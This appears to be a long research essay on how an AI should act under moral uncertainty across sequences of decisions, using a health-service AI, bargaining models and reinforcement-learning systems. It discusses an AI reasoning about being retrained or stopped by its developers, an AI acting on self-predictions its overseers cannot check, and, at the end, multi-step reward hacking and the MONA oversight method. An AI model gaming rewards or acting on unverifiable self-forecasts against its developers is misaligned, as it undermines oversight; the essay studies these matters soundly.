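An AI has unusually good reasons to doubt that it will carry out its plans, because its developers may retrain, replace or stop it. Suppose the health-service AI can close a run-down clinic now and open a better one next year. On both theories, finishing the project is worth 6 points, closing the old clinic without opening the new one is worth −4, and never starting is worth 0. There is a 0.2 chance that the developers will stop the AI and nobody will take over, a 0.5 chance that they will retrain it into a version that could finish the project but will drop it, and a 0.3 chance that it will finish.

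An actualist gives the project a 0.3 chance of success, so starting it is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1, and the AI shouldn't start. A possibilist who counts the retrained version as the same agent also includes the cases in which that version could finish, which raises the 0.3 to 0.8. Starting is then worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4, and the AI should start.

The dispute is only about retraining. If the developers stop the AI, it can't open the new clinic, so even a possibilist must allow for that chance. If they replace it with a different system, a possibilist treats that system's choices as circumstances outside the AI's control. Retraining is a hard case because it is unclear whether the new version is the same agent. If it isn't, possibilism also gives −1. It would be strange if a clinic's fate depended on whether the retrained software counts as the same agent.

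For practical purposes, the AI should use the forecast. The best reason to ignore one's own future failures is that they would otherwise become an excuse, but the AI isn't excusing a vice if its developers will be the ones to change it. The forecast also doesn't excuse the retrained version, which ought to finish the project if someone has started it, even though the earlier version was right not to count on this. Ross separates the two obligations in the same way when discussing Sally.

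The AI's position also differs from that of the rescuer with the weak heart. The heart seems irrelevant because the rescuer's later choices don't alter what Monday's rescue achieves. But the value of closing the old clinic depends on whether the AI opens the new one, so the chance that it will be stopped plainly matters.

Relying on forecasts can be dangerous, however. Like the murderer, an AI that expected its retrained self to close ten clinics unless it closed one now could conclude that it ought to close one. Even if the reasoning were sound, it would depend entirely on the AI's prediction about itself, which its developers might be unable to check. Securitism allows less of this reasoning, because the AI can't use a later act as an excuse if it could prevent that act by deciding now.

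If successive versions of the AI are separate agents, nobody may be responsible for the bad pair of decisions. One version closes the clinic and its successor changes the ambulance order, each following the same threshold. On the acts-first view, neither did anything wrong. On the plans-first view, there is no agent to blame either, because neither version had a plan containing both acts. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) considers the same problem among people and asks whether we are sure to get the best results we could together achieve if each of us always does what is right. Baum argues that a suitable form of consequentialism can guarantee this in a broad class of cases but not in all. In the AI's case, at least the developer has a plan that covers both versions, having given them the same rule.

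### When theories disagree about what to judge

The AI's moral theories may differ on whether permissibility belongs to acts or to plans. If Tarsney is right, some deontological theories apply only to single choices, while consequentialist theories can rank whole plans by their results. The AI is unsure which theory is true, so it is also unsure whether moral verdicts apply to acts or to plans.

This is a problem for the dominance test, which requires every theory to rank one plan below another. If the AI has even a one-in-a-million credence in a theory that doesn't rank plans, no plan can be dominated.

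It seems better to apply the dominance test only to theories that rank plans, and to let the others count for or against single acts. If the AI instead made up a ranking for a theory that doesn't rank plans, by counting the wrong acts in each plan, it would tell one lie to avoid telling five, which Tarsney's deontologist forbids. Even with the test restricted in this way, the AI would need some way to weigh a prohibition on one act against an improvement in a whole plan.

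The AI could also be unsure whether actualism or possibilism is true, and weighing the two views by its credence in each can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the AI knows that if it starts the new clinic, it could finish but will freely abandon the project. On an actualist theory, starting is 4 points worse than not starting. On a possibilist theory, suppose starting is 6 points better because it is part of the best plan. Suppose also that a point has the same value on both theories. With equal credences, starting has an expected advantage of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the AI starts. It then abandons the project, and the city loses 4 points.

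Both theories rank starting and abandoning the project below never starting it, so the AI has followed a dominated plan even though its exchange rate stayed fixed. The earlier guarantee doesn't apply, because it covers only an AI that will choose the best option at every step, and this one won't. The AI could avoid the loss by giving credit only to plans it will actually carry out, but that would mean accepting actualism's answer to the question it was unsure about.

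On some theories, the range of options that morality leaves open also matters. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, give the example of Sue, who has just received $30,000. She is 99% sure that she may do what she likes with it and 1% sure that she must give it all away. A rule that always prefers what is certainly permissible would require her to give it all away. On the theory she finds more credible, giving the money away is permissible, but requiring her to do so is objectionable.

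Barry and Tomlin therefore compare sets of options instead of single options. In their worked example, a consequentialist theory with a credence of 0.4 permits only A, gives B a score of −1 and gives C a score of −20. A second theory, with a credence of 0.6, permits all three but gives lower scores to sets that leave the agent less choice. The consequentialist theory scores a set by averaging the scores of its options.

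| Options the agent may choose from | Consequentialist theory | Permissive theory | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B and C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The set containing A and B has the highest score, so the agent may do either. Barry and Tomlin take an average because the agent will perform only one option from the set. Adding the scores would make a choice among a thousand minor wrongs seem as bad as being forced to commit one enormous wrong.

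An option set is therefore a menu from which the agent picks one item, while a plan is a series of choices. A good menu for each decision doesn't guarantee a good plan. Suppose the health-service AI has a credence of 0.2 in the total-health theory, 0.2 in the worst-off theory and 0.6 in a permissive theory. The permissive theory allows either choice in each decision and gives −2 to any set with only one option, though it ranks making both changes slightly below making neither. If the theories' points are comparable, the set whose only option is keeping the clinic scores −1.4, the set whose only option is closing it scores −1.8, and the set with both options scores −0.4. The last set scores highest, so the AI may close the clinic. By the same calculation it may change the ambulance order, and if it does both, it has again followed a plan that all its theories rank below doing nothing. It could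 compare menus of whole plans instead, but only if it had already decided to judge plans rather than acts.

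## Weighing theories on one scale, or letting them bargain

Ruling out dominated plans still leaves an AI with many plans to choose from. If it doesn't follow one theory throughout, it can convert every theory's points to a single scale and add them up. Or it can use a bargaining procedure that trades decisions between the theories, so that the AI follows each theory on the decisions that matter most by that theory's standards.

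Suppose the health-service AI has equal credence in its two theories and must choose sites for a hospital and a walk-in centre. The total-health theory favours the middle of the city for both, and assigns 5 points to putting the hospital there and 1 point to putting the walk-in centre there. The worst-off theory favours the poorest district for both, and assigns 1 point to putting the hospital there and 5 points to putting the walk-in centre there.

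| Hospital | Walk-in centre | Total-health theory | Worst-off theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | Poorest district | 5 | 5 |
| Poorest district | Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Poorest district | Poorest district | 0 | 6 |

If the AI tosses a fair coin for each site, all four rows are equally likely, and the expected score is 3 on each theory. Putting the hospital in the middle and the walk-in centre in the poorest district scores 5 on each, so both theories rank it above tossing coins.

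### Why a constant scale is safe

An AI that keeps its exchange rate constant avoids dominated plans, as it did in Gustafsson's Case Two. With any number of theories, the AI scores a plan p as S(p) = Σ w_T × V_T(p), where w_T is its initial credence in theory T multiplied by a fixed, positive exchange rate, and V_T(p) is the plan's expected value if T is true. A plan that is better on every theory makes every term larger, so it scores higher.

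If one worst-off point is worth k total-health points, the AI puts the hospital in the middle when k is below 5, and the walk-in centre in the poorest district when k is above 0.2. Any k between 0.2 and 5 therefore produces the plan that scores 5 on both theories. The AI doesn't have to negotiate anything, or even know about the walk-in centre when it chooses a site for the hospital. If k is outside that range, the AI chooses the sites that one theory ranks higher for both buildings, and that plan isn't dominated either.

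To end up with 1 point on each theory, the AI would need a rate of at least 5 for the hospital and at most 0.2 for the walk-in centre. No constant rate meets both conditions, but range normalisation does if the AI repeats it for each decision. It sets the rate k at exactly 5 for the hospital and 0.2 for the walk-in centre, so both decisions are ties and the AI may settle them in the worst way. If its credence in the worst-off theory were slightly above one half for the first decision and slightly below one half for the second, the rule would require that result.

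Resetting the scale also lets hopeless options affect the choice among serious ones. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Abdullah, who awards grants and is unsure whether animals count morally.

| Application | If all sentient creatures count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
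| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views and uses range normalisation. Without the migraine application, both ranges are 10, and eradicating the disease ranks first. With it, the range on the first view grows to 70, so each point on that view counts for much less, and cash for poor communities ranks first, even though nobody would fund the migraine application. Abdullah could avoid this by measuring the ranges only across undominated options, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest, but the exchange rate between the views could still differ from one round of grants to the next.

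### Where an exchange rate could come from

One source for the exchange rate between theories is their common ground. MacAskill and colleagues consider two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count. Since both treat human welfare alike, it seems natural to say that saving a human life matters equally on both, and this fixes the rate.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd doubts even this comparison and sees no principled way to settle it. If only humans count, human welfare is all that matters morally, so one could equally say that a human life matters more on that version.

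Lloyd also thinks some theories, such as total and average utilitarianism, clearly have no common rate. Suppose we set the rate so that the stakes are equal on both views when the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion and average happiness halves. At that rate, if the population instead grows from 6 billion to 7 billion and average happiness falls by 0.1%, the stakes are about 83 times as high on the total view as on the average view. Lloyd concludes that no rate is plausible in every case. But a constant rate is supposed to let the relative stakes vary from one choice to another. The AI could keep the stakes equal in every choice only by resetting the rate each time, which leads to dominated plans.

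Makins thinks the trouble comes from trying to get numbers from the theories. Agents should instead ask how much they desire option A on the supposition that theory T is true. They should then choose the option that maximises Σ P(T) × d(A|T), where P(T) is their credence in T and d(A|T) is the strength of that desire. All these desires belong to one agent, so they are already on one scale. The method even works for theories that supply no numbers. For example, someone can suppose that the commandment against false witness is binding and ask how much they want to tell a friend the painful truth about their singing.

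The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that comparing desires across different suppositions is confused, because a supposition is a standpoint for judging things and not part of what we judge. Makins replies that we compare beliefs across suppositions without difficulty. For example, we can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. The reply seems right, and a scale of desire is at least easier to believe in than a universal scale of moral value.

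But having a single scale now doesn't guarantee having the same one next year. Makins is concerned with instrumental rationality, or how well agents pursue their ends. This doesn't require agents to care about morality to any particular degree, or to keep caring to the same degree. If the AI cared a great deal about the worst-off theory's demands when it sited the hospital and very little when it sited the walk-in centre, it could end up with 1 point on each theory. To avoid this, it would have to work out the desires once and record the resulting rate. It is also unclear whether an AI has desires of the right kind, since Makins means a real psychological quantity. If it doesn't, its developers would have to supply the numbers, and they might disagree.

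### Theories with enormous stakes

On a constant scale, a theory in which the AI has very little credence can determine what it does. Suppose the health-service AI has a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which using any medicine tested on animals is an atrocity, 10,000 points worse than not using it. At equal rates, the theory adds 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points against using the medicine, more than either of the AI's main theories assigns to the site of a hospital. The AI might then withhold most medicines, and would continue to do so as long as its credence and its rate stayed the same.

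*Moral Uncertainty* calls such results fanatical. People who design artificial agents also worry about this problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) objects that a few theories with low credence could completely determine an agent's behaviour, and proposes other methods. The dominance test doesn't rule out withholding the medicines, because that is best on one of the AI's theories.

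Making many decisions doesn't help the AI either. Someone who bets on dice thousands of times can expect good and bad luck to even out, which is one reason to maximise expected winnings. Lloyd points out that moral errors don't even out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every choice of the same type. If the theory about medicines is false, the AI loses every time it acts on that theory.

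Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is correct, partly because of Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule that avoids fanaticism is timid. A timid rule sometimes forbids accepting a tiny fall in the probability of a good outcome, however much better the outcome becomes.

Makins argues that an agent doesn't have to desire things as strongly as a theory requires, so a theory with extreme stakes will outweigh the others only if the agent's own desires are that extreme. An AI can safely discount a given theory by the same factor every time, because that just changes the theory's exchange rate, but it isn't safe to discount a theory only when the stakes look outlandish. In the earlier case of three proposals, on each theory one proposal was 5 points worse than rejecting it and the other two were 1 point better. Suppose the AI treats any loss above 1.5 points as a loss of 1.5.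 Each proposal then has an expected value of (1 + 1 − 1.5)/3, or about 0.17, so the AI accepts all three, although rejecting them all is better on every theory.

### Letting theories negotiate

Bargaining doesn't need an exchange rate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine the theories as negotiators and ask what deal they would reach. (To say that a theory gains from a deal is to say that the result is better according to that theory.) They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people, adjusted to allow for unequal credences. With two theories, the AI chooses the option that maximises

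(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u is the option's expected score on each theory, d is the score if the theories fail to agree, and p is the credence. The pair of scores without a deal is called the disagreement point.

If the AI would decide where to put the hospital and the walk-in centre by tossing coins when there is no deal, the disagreement point is 3 on each theory. The trade scores 5 on each, a gain of 2. Putting both buildings in the middle would leave the worst-off theory with 0, which is worse than no deal, so its negotiator would refuse.

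Multiplying all the worst-off theory's scores by a thousand would multiply every option's result in the formula by the same amount, leaving the choice unchanged. A theory therefore can't determine the choice just by assigning higher stakes, but real differences in stakes, if there are any, don't affect the bargain either. Lloyd considers an agent that moves its credence from one theory to another that is identical except that everything matters a hundred times as much. Averaging gives the new theory far more influence than the old one had, but bargaining gives it no more. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks comparisons between theories are impossible.

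The weakest part of the bargaining approach is the disagreement point, the outcome assumed if the theories fail to agree. Nothing actually happens when moral theories fail to agree, so someone has to choose this outcome. It could be a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals our credence in it, the worst available result on each theory, or doing nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest picking whichever works best.

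The choice matters because a theory with a lot to lose if bargaining fails is in a weak position. Suppose the AI must choose between two options and has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, with each theory favouring a different option by 1 point. On the likely theory, failing to agree would be 100 points worse than its less favoured option. On the unlikely theory, it would be no worse than that theory's less favoured option. The Nash solution then selects the unlikely theory's favourite. Bargaining resists fanaticism better than averaging does, but a theory with very low credence can still decide the outcome.

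### One decision or a whole future

Coin tosses and trades gave different results for the two sites. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this difference is a serious problem for bargaining. Their example is Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a commonsense theory.

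| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one; reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die; reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one; help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die; help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and Jenny tosses a coin each time. Her expected score is 0 on both theories, and she has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to the homeless, which scores −9 on both. If the theories bargain over both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both.

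The answer therefore depends on how much of her life Jenny includes in the bargain. Ideally she would include all of it, with every contingency, but that is far too much to calculate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller scope is arbitrary. Averaging avoids the problem as long as the theories treat the decisions as separable. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one version of averaging. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open whether it is.

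Bargaining can lead to the same plan as averaging. Maximising Nash's product is the same as maximising the sum of p × log(u − d) over the theories. Near the solution, an extra point for a theory adds p/(u − d) to this sum. So if the AI bargains over its whole future at once, and may randomise, the deal it reaches is also one of the best plans for an averaging AI that weights each theory by its credence divided by its gain from the deal. In the case of the two sites, both theories gain 2, so the weights are equal and the exchange rate is one to one. If all the worst-off theory's scores were a thousand times larger, its gain would be too, and each of its points would count for a thousandth as much.

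A complete bargain is therefore one way to set an exchange rate. Once the AI has the rate, it can make decisions one at a time without renegotiating. But it still has to decide what the original bargain covers, just as a resolute AI has to decide when its plan begins.

### Theories as property owners

In Lloyd's model, each theory owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. It can spend its share, trade it, or sign contracts with other theories. Without a deal, each theory spends its own share, so the disagreement point is no longer a matter of taste. Suppose a banker wants to give away her earnings and has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Lloyd thinks she should split the money 60–40, whereas averaging would usually send it all to one cause.

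The contracts can cover future choices. In one of Lloyd's cases, an agent with equal credence in two theories can spend 100 units now on D or E and another 100 later on E or F. The first theory gives 10 points for each unit spent on D, 2 for E and 1 for F, and the second gives 1, 2 and 10. If each theory spends half of each budget separately, the agent buys 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which scores 750 on both theories. If they agree to spend the first budget entirely on D and the second entirely on F, the agent scores 1,100 on both.

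Lloyd says this agreement still holds if the agent breaks it at the first stage, so an agent that wrongly spends the first budget on E should still spend the second on F. The first theory then scores only 300. Lloyd replies that this theory got what it bargained for, since it determined what the agent should have done. An AI's designers might not be very reassured by this if mistakes were common.

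For choices that can't be divided, such as where to put a hospital, each theory gets lottery tickets in proportion to its credence and can trade them. To choose among deals, Lloyd replaces Nash's formula with a method based on how each theory ranks the acceptable deals. It picks the deal whose lowest ranking by any theory is as high as possible. Because the method uses rankings, it works even for theories that don't assign expected values to gambles.

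Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a similar model, the "moral marketplace", but return to Nash's formula. In one example, Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours creating happy people and another that condemns creating anyone. If each theory spends half her savings as it likes, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the two cancel out. Both theories would prefer her to spend everything on bed nets against malaria, so they sign a contract to do that. Without contracts, giving each theory property rights over its share would lead to a dominated plan.

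The lotteries are harder to accept. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The theories have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is plausible. They also offer a version without lotteries, in which the agent takes the option the lottery would be most likely to select.

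They answer Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's worry about scope with a principle they call decisionism, under which the theories bargain over the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both of her choices together, so she should bargain over them together. No human can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so nobody has to bargain over one. This seems sensible for people. For an AI, it means that the right answer depends partly on the AI's capacity to plan, so an upgrade could change what it ought to do even if its credences and options stayed the same. Decisionism also doesn't help with decisions the AI can't foresee.

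### A party the AI no longer believes in

Suppose the AI has put the hospital in the middle, on the understanding that the walk-in centre will go to the poorest district. It then reads a powerful argument that lowers its credence in the worst-off theory from 0.5 to 0.05. There are at least four views about what it should do next.

| View | Chance that the walk-in centre goes to the poorest district |
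|---|---|
| Keep the original bargain | 100% |
| Work out what the bargain would have been with today's credences | 18% |
| Forget the past and hold a new lottery | 5% |
| Average at a constant rate of one to one | 0% |

The 18% comes from Lloyd's rule that an agent should do what it would now be bound to do if it had always had its present credences and evidence. With a credence of 0.05, the worst-off theory would have started with a 5% chance of choosing each site. It would have traded its chance of choosing the hospital site for a larger chance of choosing the walk-in site. Any increase between 1 and 25 percentage points would have been acceptable to both theories, and Lloyd's method picks the midpoint, 13, which brings the total to 18%.

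Lloyd argues that agents shouldn't be governed by the "dead hand" of their past credences. His argument is appealing, since it would be odd for the AI to defer to a theory it now considers 95% likely to be false. Breaking the bargain also doesn't wrong anyone, because moral theories aren't people.

But the rule has a drawback, which is clearest when the facts change. In another of Lloyd's cases, an agent has a 20% chance of receiving a second budget. One theory rates the other's preferred use of that budget as very bad, so it gives up its share of the first budget as insurance. In return, 75% of any second budget will go to the use it prefers, up from 50%. If the second budget arrives, Lloyd works out the bargain again as if the agent had always known that it would, and the share falls to 55%. Judged at the start, the original contract was worth about 36 points to the insured theory, compared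 with 0 for no deal. If the theory gives up its full share of the first budget and then gets only 55% of the second, the arrangement is worth about −33, which is worse than having no insurance.

Renegotiation can even lead to a dominated plan. In Gustafsson's Case Two, Lloyd's rule has the AI use what it knows after reading the argument, including that the other decision will never come up. The theories then have nothing to trade, so the AI makes the change with probability 0.6, which both theories rank below leaving everything alone. Before the AI read the argument, they would have agreed to leave everything alone, but Lloyd's rule disregards that agreement.

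A contract, like a resolute AI's plan, can allow for new evidence in advance by specifying what will cancel it. Suppose the AI knew from the start that an argument would raise its credence in one theory or the other to 0.95, with equal probability. If the worst-off theory is true, the argument has only a 5% chance of going against it. The theory's expected loss from a clause that would then cancel its claim to the walk-in centre is therefore only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points. If the total-health theory is true, the clause has a 95% chance of taking effect, so that theory's expected gain is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points.

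An averaging AI has a clause like this built in, so it never has to decide whether an old bargain still binds it. At a rate of one to one, it puts the walk-in centre in the poorest district as long as its credence in the worst-off theory is above one sixth, since 5 × 1/6 equals 1 × 5/6.

No contract can cover every case. If the AI's credence collapses because of a theory nobody thought of, Lloyd's renegotiation is a reasonable guess at what the parties would have agreed to. But the AI has more reason to keep the original bargain if the collapse happens because developers retrained it for an unrelated reason.

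## What a long-running AI may do

Researchers have built a few AI systems that act under several moral theories at once. Most run in toy worlds, but to program each one, researchers had to decide whether its rule applied to acts or to plans.

### Theories that vote at every step

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents by trial and error to earn a high score. They point out that philosophers usually discuss options as if an agent could choose a whole possible world. A trained agent instead takes small steps, such as moving one square, that affect which choices it faces later.

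Their agents choose one act at a time, but they score each act under each theory by its long-term results. For theory T, the score Q_T(s, a) is the total choiceworthiness the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, which is a compromise among all the theories. The utilitarian score for an act therefore doesn't assume that the agent will behave like a utilitarian afterwards. This is sophisticated choice, and it gives the actualist's answer to Professor Procrastinate. The credences stay fixed during a run. Designers could set them from their own beliefs or from a survey, and an agent trained with many credences can take new ones without retraining.

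Ecoffet and Lehman tested two ways of combining the scores.

- Nash voting: each theory has a budget of votes for a whole episode, which is one run of the task. At every step it can spend votes for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The theories train against one another, so they learn to vote tactically.
- Variance voting: there is no budget. The agent divides each theory's scores by their typical spread, weights them by credence and adds them up.

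The tests took place in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent flips a switch that sends it into one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory mainly counts people whom the agent harms by acting. Under Nash voting, the more credible theory always determined the choice, however large X was, because the votes could not be used on anything else. When an episode contained two trolley problems, and the number of people endangered by the second was not known in advance, the theories saved votes for the second if the first had low stakes. Under variance voting, the choice depended on X in both versions.

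A harder version adds a large man whom the agent can push onto the track to stop the trolley.

| | Push the man | Switch, hitting 2 people | Do nothing, hitting X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, the switch is an obvious compromise. Variance voting chose it when the credences were similar, but Nash voting almost never did, because a slight lead in credence let a theory's top-ranked option win.

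Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory recommends pressing it, but its presence often changed the agent's choice from flipping the switch to doing nothing. This happened because the button spreads out the utilitarian scores, which reduces the weight of each utilitarian point. If X is 5 and the agent calculates the spreads for this one choice, adding the button reduces that weight from 25% to about 3% of a deontological point's weight.

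In the experiments, the agent averaged the spread over all the situations it typically met, so each theory had one weight and the exchange rate between theories stayed constant for the whole run. If the theories also discount the future equally, the fully trained agent's plan can't be dominated. But this guarantee holds only while the rate stays constant. If a city acquired a dangerous new option after the clinic had closed, and developers recalculated the spreads, the AI could change the ambulance order using a rate at which it would have kept the clinic open. Ecoffet and Lehman also describe a case in which the spreads never settle during training, although they did settle in the experiments.

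Nash voting can also prevent the bad pair. Suppose both theories have equal credence and equal budgets, and both decisions fall within one foreseeable episode. The best strategy for the worst-off theory is to use its votes to keep the clinic open, and the best strategy for the total-health theory is to use its votes to leave the ambulances alone, because each could lose 3 points on that decision and gain only 1 on the other. The clinic and the ambulances then stay as they are, which is the right result. But if each year is a separate episode with a fresh budget, both votes are ties and the bad pair is possible again.

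### Planning around lost insulin

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, built a system that judges whole plans. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice made up of situations, actions and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. Their "multi-moral" version adds a set of moral theories. A theory can score results with numbers or just record whether the agent has broken a rule. The theories have ranks instead of credences, and a higher-ranked theory overrides a lower one. Users express moral uncertainty between two theories by giving them the same rank.

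The example is an old puzzle about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, an insulin delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, his chance of surviving each hour is 0.4, so his chance of surviving both is 0.16. If he steals, both people live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting, so a utilitarian theory favours stealing. An absolute rule against theft favours waiting.

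The planner first searches the possible plans and discards any that another plan beats on at least one score and equals on the rest. It then compares the remaining plans by hypothetical retrospection, which Kolker and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each way a plan could turn out, the planner checks whether the agent could look back and fault the decision. Under a given moral theory, the agent can fault it if another plan could have turned out better and the agent had reason to expect that it would. The planner adds up these faults, weighted by the probability of each outcome, to get a total that Kolker and colleagues call non-acceptability, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

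In the full experiment, the delivery is 200 minutes away, and every ten minutes Hal decides what to do. He might get caught, he can leave Carla money, and she may die without her insulin.

| Theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, with equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
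| Both with equal rank, plus an absolute rule against theft | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a rule allowing theft with compensation, both ranked above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The planner discards dominated plans before it chooses, so an agent that follows the chosen plan to the end avoids dominated plans. The agent is in effect resolute, because it calculates a plan once and then carries it out. If it ran the planner again halfway through, it would compare a different set of plans and might switch to another one.

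Ranks are also much cruder than credences, since two theories with equal rank are treated the same whether the designers think the first is 51% or 99% likely to be true. And the method is slow, because the number of ways a plan can turn out may grow exponentially with its length. The insulin case has only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues recommend their planner for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny, and running a health service for years is a large problem.

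### Credences that vary with the situation

Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot gives less credence to utilitarianism when consequences are hard to predict. They would also give less credence to rule-based theories in situations their rules weren't written for. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park should carry less weight when someone inside needs an ambulance.

This can cause problems across a series of choices even if the AI uses the same credences for every option within each choice. Suppose the health-service AI starts with equal credence in its two theories. In the clinic decision, it finds the worst-off theory's verdict hard to work out and gives that theory a reliability of 0.25. One of Szabo and Modgil's formulas multiplies each credence by the theory's reliability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives credences of 0.8 in the total-health theory and 0.2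 in the worst-off theory. At equal rates, closing the clinic is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the AI closes it. A year later, the AI gives the total-health theory a reliability of 0.25 instead, and the same arithmetic leads it to change the ambulance order.

The other formula takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability, then rescales. It is more cautious here, giving credences of two thirds and one third, so the clinic stays open. But it too produces the bad pair if the reliability falls below one sixth. With either formula, the credences shift like an exchange rate, even though the AI has learned nothing about which theory is true.

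Other recent work on language models mostly treats situations separately. *MoralReason* (2025) uses 680 morally ambiguous scenarios to train models to apply a chosen framework, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, to new cases. *MET* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to choose how to handle moral uncertainty in a given situation, with options such as committing to one theory, picking the most probable answer, maximising expected value and avoiding the worst outcome. A model that picked a new method for every decision would have even less protection against dominated plans than the AI with the 50% threshold, which used one rule throughout.

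*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that fulfils a duty to bring something about by following a whole course of action, while moral constraints filter out single actions that are too likely to lead to a violation. This division fits the way many people think about duties and prohibitions. But the filter faces the skiers' problem if it checks each action's risk separately.

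### Limits on a step and limits on a run

A designer can limit what an AI does at each step or over a whole run. Kolker and colleagues use a limit on the whole run, because an AI that manages a firm's investments might otherwise keep giving to charity until the firm went bankrupt. They set a budget and discard every plan whose expected cost exceeds it. The AI can then donate for a while and stop, even if only the date has changed. In a run that counted only Carla's welfare and the cost of delay, the planner picked the best plan for her within the budget.

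In engineering, a constrained Markov decision process is a decision process with a limit on an expected total. Such a limit can have odd effects. Suppose the coming winter is equally likely to be mild or hard, and the AI can use a cheap night rota in either case.

| | Money saved | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap rota in a mild winter | 1 | 4 |
| Cheap rota in a hard winter | 5 | 16 |

If the limit on expected harm is 8, the AI can't plan to use the cheap rota in both mild and hard winters, since the expected harm would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. It saves the most by using the cheap rota only in a hard winter, which brings the expected harm to exactly 8. If the winter turns out mild, the AI must then pay for the full rota, although the cheap one would do only 4 points of harm. If the AI instead applied the limit afresh once it knew the weather, it could use the cheap rota in a mild winter but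 not in a hard one. So a limit on expected totals violates separability, because what the AI may do in a mild winter depends on what it would have done in a hard one.

A limit on the harm the AI actually does avoids this problem. With a limit of 8, it may use the cheap rota in a mild winter but not in a hard one. Past acts still matter, as they did for Huemer's jurors. If the AI has already done 5 points of harm this year, another 4 would take it over the limit. Designers can account for this by including the running total in the description of the AI's situation. Two AIs with different totals are then in different situations, and standard planning methods still work.

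The health service could use the same idea as a simple safeguard. Its AI could keep a ledger of what its decisions have gained or lost on each theory, and refuse any act that would put every theory's total below zero. After the clinic closes, the totals are 1 and −3. Changing the ambulance order would make them −2 and −2, so the AI would refuse. The ledger needs no exchange rate between the theories, and an auditor could check it.

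The ledger is a weak safeguard, however. An AI that had gained 50 points on both theories could make twenty-five bad pairs before the ledger stopped it. Resetting the totals every January would prevent that, but it would also allow a bad pair that spanned the new year. The ledger also compares the AI's record only with doing nothing. When the AI chose sites for ten buildings, the ledger would have accepted a split that earned 8 and 4 points on the two theories, even though another split earned 16 and 12.

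### The safety case for short-sighted agents

The ledger and the planners give an AI more memory or foresight. Some safety researchers want to give it less, because an agent that plans far ahead can find strategies its overseers don't understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. Each step may look harmless on its own.

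Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an act for everything that follows from it. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the agent learns to maximise only the reward for its immediate step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. "Myopic" describes only the training target, and the overseer still thinks ahead. The agent can learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

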